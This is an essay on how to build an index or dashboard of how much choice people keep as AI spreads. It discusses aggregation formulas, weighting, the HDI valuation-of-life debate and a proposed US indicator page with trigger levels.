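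How well other developers substitute for working by hand depends on what people want to do. They are an excellent substitute for people who want to leave a supplier that has doubled its price, but no help to people who want to stop using AI for some task. An elasticity of substitution between the extremes seems reasonable, but no experiment would show whether it should be 1 or 2, and the choice matters because World A ranks higher at 2 and lower at 1.

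The method also affects which areas a government has most reason to improve. In World A, raising fallback capacity from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.02 to the arithmetic mean, and so does raising the developer score from 0.8 to 0.9. The first change adds 0.08 to the geometric mean, while the second adds only 0.01. The OECD handbook counts this stronger incentive to work on the weakest area as an advantage of the geometric mean.

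Some methods allow no compensation, and the handbook recommends considering them when several goals are equally important. One such method compares two countries on each indicator and counts how many each country wins. Because this method ignores the size of each gap, World A beats World B four to one, even though the method might seem to favour World B.

### When the weights change the winner

Equal weights put 20 percent on each indicator. If fallback capacity gets a weight of w and the other four share the rest, the scores for World A are

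Arithmetic mean = 0.8 − 0.7 × w

Geometric mean = 0.8^(1 − w) × 0.1^w

World B stays at 0.60 whatever the weights.

| Weight on fallback capacity (percent) | World A, arithmetic | World A, geometric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

As the weight rises, World B overtakes World A at 14 percent with the geometric mean and at 29 percent with the arithmetic mean. Equal weights fall between these thresholds, so the ranking depends on which mean is used.

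The handbook treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements, and says that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence for choosing others. It uses the Technology Achievement Index, an old United Nations index that combines eight indicators, to show how much the choice of weights can matter. South Korea ranks fifth among 23 countries with equal weights, but second with weights based on asking experts which indicator in each pair matters more.

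Several statistical methods for setting weights would give fallback capacity too little weight, even though they look more objective. Principal components analysis gives little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the others, but that indicator may be the only one that adds new information. Weighting by data quality would favour chip sales over drills, because far more people have counted chips. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. If a government's worst problem were that its staff couldn't work without AI, this method would give that problem little weight.

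Asking people to set the weights would be more honest. In a budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the indicators, and the average allocation becomes the weights. The handbook considers this workable for up to about ten indicators, but warns that experts may give points to whatever needs urgent action instead of what matters most. It also suggests that ordinary voters are the right experts for the broadest political questions. One such question is arguably how much being able to do without AI matters compared with being able to change supplier.

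The publisher of an index should then test how much the result depends on these choices. If every set of weights that adds up to 100 percent is equally likely, World A ranks higher than the other world 74 percent of the time with the arithmetic mean, 45 percent with the geometric mean and never with the minimum. If the three methods are also equally likely, it ranks higher 40 percent of the time. The publisher would have to report that the ranking of these worlds depends on the formula, even though the scores contain no measurement error.

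### The price of a year of life

In 2010, UNDP changed the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a high score in one area could no longer fully make up for a low one in another. Klugman and Kovacevic give the example that access to education is of little use to someone who is starving.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to the monetary values that the index's new formula implicitly placed on a year of life. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies such a value, which is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, that was $0.51 a year, so a policy that raised average annual income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest country, a year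 of life was valued at over 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe, although average income was only 460 times as high.

The formula shows where the 51 cents comes from. UNDP set the lowest possible values at $163 for income and 20 years for life expectancy, and it scores income on a logarithmic scale. The exchange rate is then

Extra income per year of life = income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

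Zimbabwe's average income was about $176 and its life expectancy about 47 years, which gives roughly 50 cents. Its income was barely above the floor, so its income score was close to zero. A tiny rise in income therefore multiplied that score, and in a geometric mean, multiplying any one score multiplies the whole index.

Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the report, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and doesn't put a value on life. An extra dollar adds almost nothing to the capabilities of someone in a rich country, so it takes a great many dollars there to match the contribution of a year of life. He also defended the aim of the change, arguing that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should give health a higher priority than before, which the old formula didn't allow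 for. The practical effect was small, with Africa's average score falling from 64.1 to 62.3 percent of the world average.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered part of this well by pointing out that Rodríguez couldn't treat the exchange rates as irrelevant and also reject the old formula because its exchange rates were fixed. Ravallion agreed that they shouldn't be fixed but proposed using the Chakravarty index, which also limits substitution. However, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this index has more sensible exchange rates than the HDI but less sensible rankings.

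Ravallion seems right that the publisher of any index should calculate and print these exchange rates, which UNDP's reports had never discussed explicitly. Doing so for an index of retained choice would quickly reveal a similar problem. Suppose World A's fallback score rose from 0.01 to 0.02. The other four scores could then all fall from 0.80 to about 0.67 without lowering the geometric mean. If the fallback score is the share of its old work that an organisation can do without AI, the unemployment office that used to settle 1,000 claims a day could now settle 20 without AI instead of 10. Hardly anyone would accept a large loss of democracy in exchange for that.

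One advantage of the geometric mean is that its rankings don't depend on the indicators' upper bounds. Changing an upper bound multiplies every score on that indicator by the same number, which can easily change a ranking based on the arithmetic mean. For example, if a different upper bound doubled both worlds' fallback scores, World B would overtake World A on the arithmetic mean by 0.72 to 0.68. The lower bound matters for both kinds of mean, and the Zimbabwe example shows how much.

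### What goes wrong with these five indicators

An index of retained choice would also combine indicators that cover different areas, a problem the HDI mostly avoids because UNDP measures all three of its components for whole countries. The count of frontier developers covers the world, democracy scores cover countries, and a drill covers one office. In an index of countries, Denmark and South Sudan would get the same score for the world count of developers, so including it wouldn't help compare them. Averaging that score with a drill result from one Danish town would produce a number that doesn't describe Denmark or the town.

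One way to combine the indicators is to measure them all from the position of people in one country. For example, we could count how many AI developers a Danish hospital could switch to, and how many of those answer to a non-American government. Drills would need a random sample of the country's organisations, which no country has yet.

Some indicators also share causes. Two strongly correlated indicators with weights of 20 percent each can amount to one indicator with a weight of 40 percent. *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) reports that critics have long complained about the high correlation between the HDI's components. Among the five proxies, developers and compute are the obvious example, because a lab that can't get chips can't stay at the frontier. If a chip shortage lowered both scores by 0.2, the arithmetic mean would fall by 0.08, compared with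 0.05 if the index included only one of them.

Averaging the pair first and counting the result as one indicator would help. World A would then score 0.63 and World B 0.60. But a correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may still have measured different things. The developer and compute indicators could also diverge if labs learned to train good models with far fewer chips.

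A wider common cause is AI taking over human work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this weakens people's influence over the economy, culture and the state together. It could raise the delegated share and reduce both fallback capacity and the state's need for its citizens, all within a few years. If several indicators worsened sharply, an average couldn't show whether one problem was appearing several times or several problems were making each other worse.

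People disagree about whether a higher developer count is better, since more developers make it easier to change supplier but harder to stop AI development. The designers of an index have to choose. If they decide that fewer developers are better, World A's score on this indicator changes from 0.8 to 0.2 and World B's from 0.6 to 0.4. The arithmetic means are then 0.54 for World A and 0.56 for World B, so World B ranks higher even though nothing in either world has changed.

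No single formula suits every pair of indicators, either. People need both democracy and state capacity, so a low score on one should limit the value of the other, as it does in a geometric mean. Delegation and fallback capacity need a different formula, because taking decisions back from AI matters much more to an office that couldn't manage without it than to one that could. If an office raises its delegation score from 0.4 to 0.5 by handing less to AI, the geometric mean of its delegation and fallback scores rises by 0.07 if its fallback score is 0.9, but by only 0.02 if its fallback score is 0.1. The office that needs the change more therefore gets less credit for it. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.05 for both offices, which is better but still gives no extra credit to the office with less fallback capacity.

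Averages can also hide a failure within a single indicator. In a country with equal-sized unemployment offices, for example, caseworkers might each need to settle 7 claims a day without AI to cover the urgent ones. If they manage 10 in half the offices and 4 in the other half, the national average is 7. But the weaker offices would leave three in seven of their urgent claims unsettled, so about a fifth of the country's urgent claimants would have to wait for their money.

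### Two attempts

Kim and colleagues have done the most work on the theory of an index. Their proposed AI Power Disparity Index covers four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. It would record six things about each group's power over another. Suppose a cloud company wants a university lab to drop a critical study. The company's chips are its base of power, and threatening to withdraw them is its means. The scope is the set of things the company can get the lab to do, such as dropping the study, and the degree is how much more likely the lab becomes to do each one. The last two are the company's cost of making the threat and the lab's cost of complying.

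Four groups make 12 directed pairs, so the index would need at least 72 entries, even without splitting the technology sector into giants and startups. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. Their index would closely resemble a dashboard, because they plan to publish a profile of each group, an assessment of each pair and a written report.

They recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups would answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is a good idea here because someone from a small charity may not want to contradict a famous professor or an executive in person. But the experts could still settle on a mistake. Running a second panel with different members would show how much the result depends on who takes part.

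The index's main gap as a measure of retained choice is that all four groups consist of people. If ministries, companies, universities and charities all handed most of their decisions to AI systems at the same speed, the balance of power between them might not change, and the index could stay level while people in all four groups lost control. The index would be more useful for detecting whether some people are gaining power over others through AI.

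The website *Tracking AI Influence* instead presents individual indicators of AI's growing influence over economic, cultural and social systems, next to recent news about gradual disempowerment. Keeping the indicators separate avoids most of the problems with averages. But AI can gain influence without people losing choice, as when an office relies heavily on an AI system that it could stop using tomorrow. A news feed also gives no total to compare its stories against, so ten stories about officials deferring to chatbots might reflect a growing problem or just growing interest among journalists.

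A dashboard still involves value judgements. Its designers decide what to include and what to put at the top, and readers weight the indicators themselves, probably without noticing. The advantage is that a reader who disagrees can look at the figures and reach a different conclusion. The site loads its figures live, so anyone who wants to follow a trend should save dated copies.

### A page for one country

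For now, a dashboard is the better choice for these indicators, provided that each figure comes with a range, a date and a trigger level at which somebody has to act. Setting trigger levels also takes judgement, and *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists thresholds among the things researchers still need to develop. But people can debate one trigger at a time, which is much easier than debating five weights and a formula.

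The table fills in such a page for the United States, which has some of the best data. The triggers are suggestions.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Range | Period | Trigger | Passed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers (world) | 3 | 2 with the top score, at least 5 within 180 days of it | October to December 2026 | Fewer than 3 within 180 days | No |
| Effective number of compute owners (world) | 7.9 | 7.0 to 8.5 | End of 2025 | Below 5.6 | No |
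| Liberal democracy score (US) | 0.57 | Roughly 0.52 to 0.62 | 2025 | A fall of more than 0.1 within ten years | Yes |
| Share of decisions delegated to AI (US) | Not measured | Unknown | None | A public service ends human review of refusals | Unknown |
| Fallback capacity (US) | Not measured | Unknown | None | An essential service misses the pass mark in a drill | Unknown |

The developer row counts each company separately, so a strict test of which companies depend on others' chips could lower the count. Because the row's direction is disputed, the page should also state how many governments would have to agree to a halt. For the developers at the very top, that number is one because all of them are American.

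The trigger for compute is the effective number of owners of all the world's chips that corresponds to an HHI of 1,800, the US threshold for high concentration. Among the companies that could rent a million H100-equivalents to a single developer, the effective number is only about 3.2, already well below the trigger. A publisher should therefore decide which group to count before setting the trigger level, and could reasonably print both versions.

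The third row covers only democracy, because the best series on state capacity ends in 2015. Its range uses the typical error for a country in the middle of V-Dem's scale. The score fell by 0.18 in 2025 alone, so even a much less sensitive trigger would have gone off.

The Census Bureau's finding that 25 percent of US employers use AI belongs in a footnote rather than the fourth row, because it doesn't show what employers let AI decide. For fallback capacity, the best field studies cover a few dozen doctors in Poland and Norway and don't show whether an American benefits office could work without AI. The handbook describes ways to estimate missing values from the available ones, but it also quotes a warning that the practice is "both seductive and dangerous", and here there are no measured countries to estimate from. Leaving the two rows out of a composite index would imply that they don't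 matter, and guessing their scores could produce almost any result. With equal weights, two unknown scores leave the arithmetic mean uncertain by 0.4, nearly seven times the gap between World A and World B.

Each trigger also needs a named body and a planned response. If a benefits agency fails a drill, the rules could require its minister to publish a recovery plan within 60 days and pause further staff cuts until the agency passes. The democracy trigger is harder, because a government that has weakened the checks on itself is unlikely to act on a score that shows it has done so. The response would have to come from others, such as US states, courts, or allied governments that depend on American models and could start paying for alternatives.

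Some newspapers will still want a one-line summary. The publisher could give them "one trigger passed, two not passed, two unknown". This is a crude composite that weights every trigger equally, but it lists missing measurements as unknown, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for good news.
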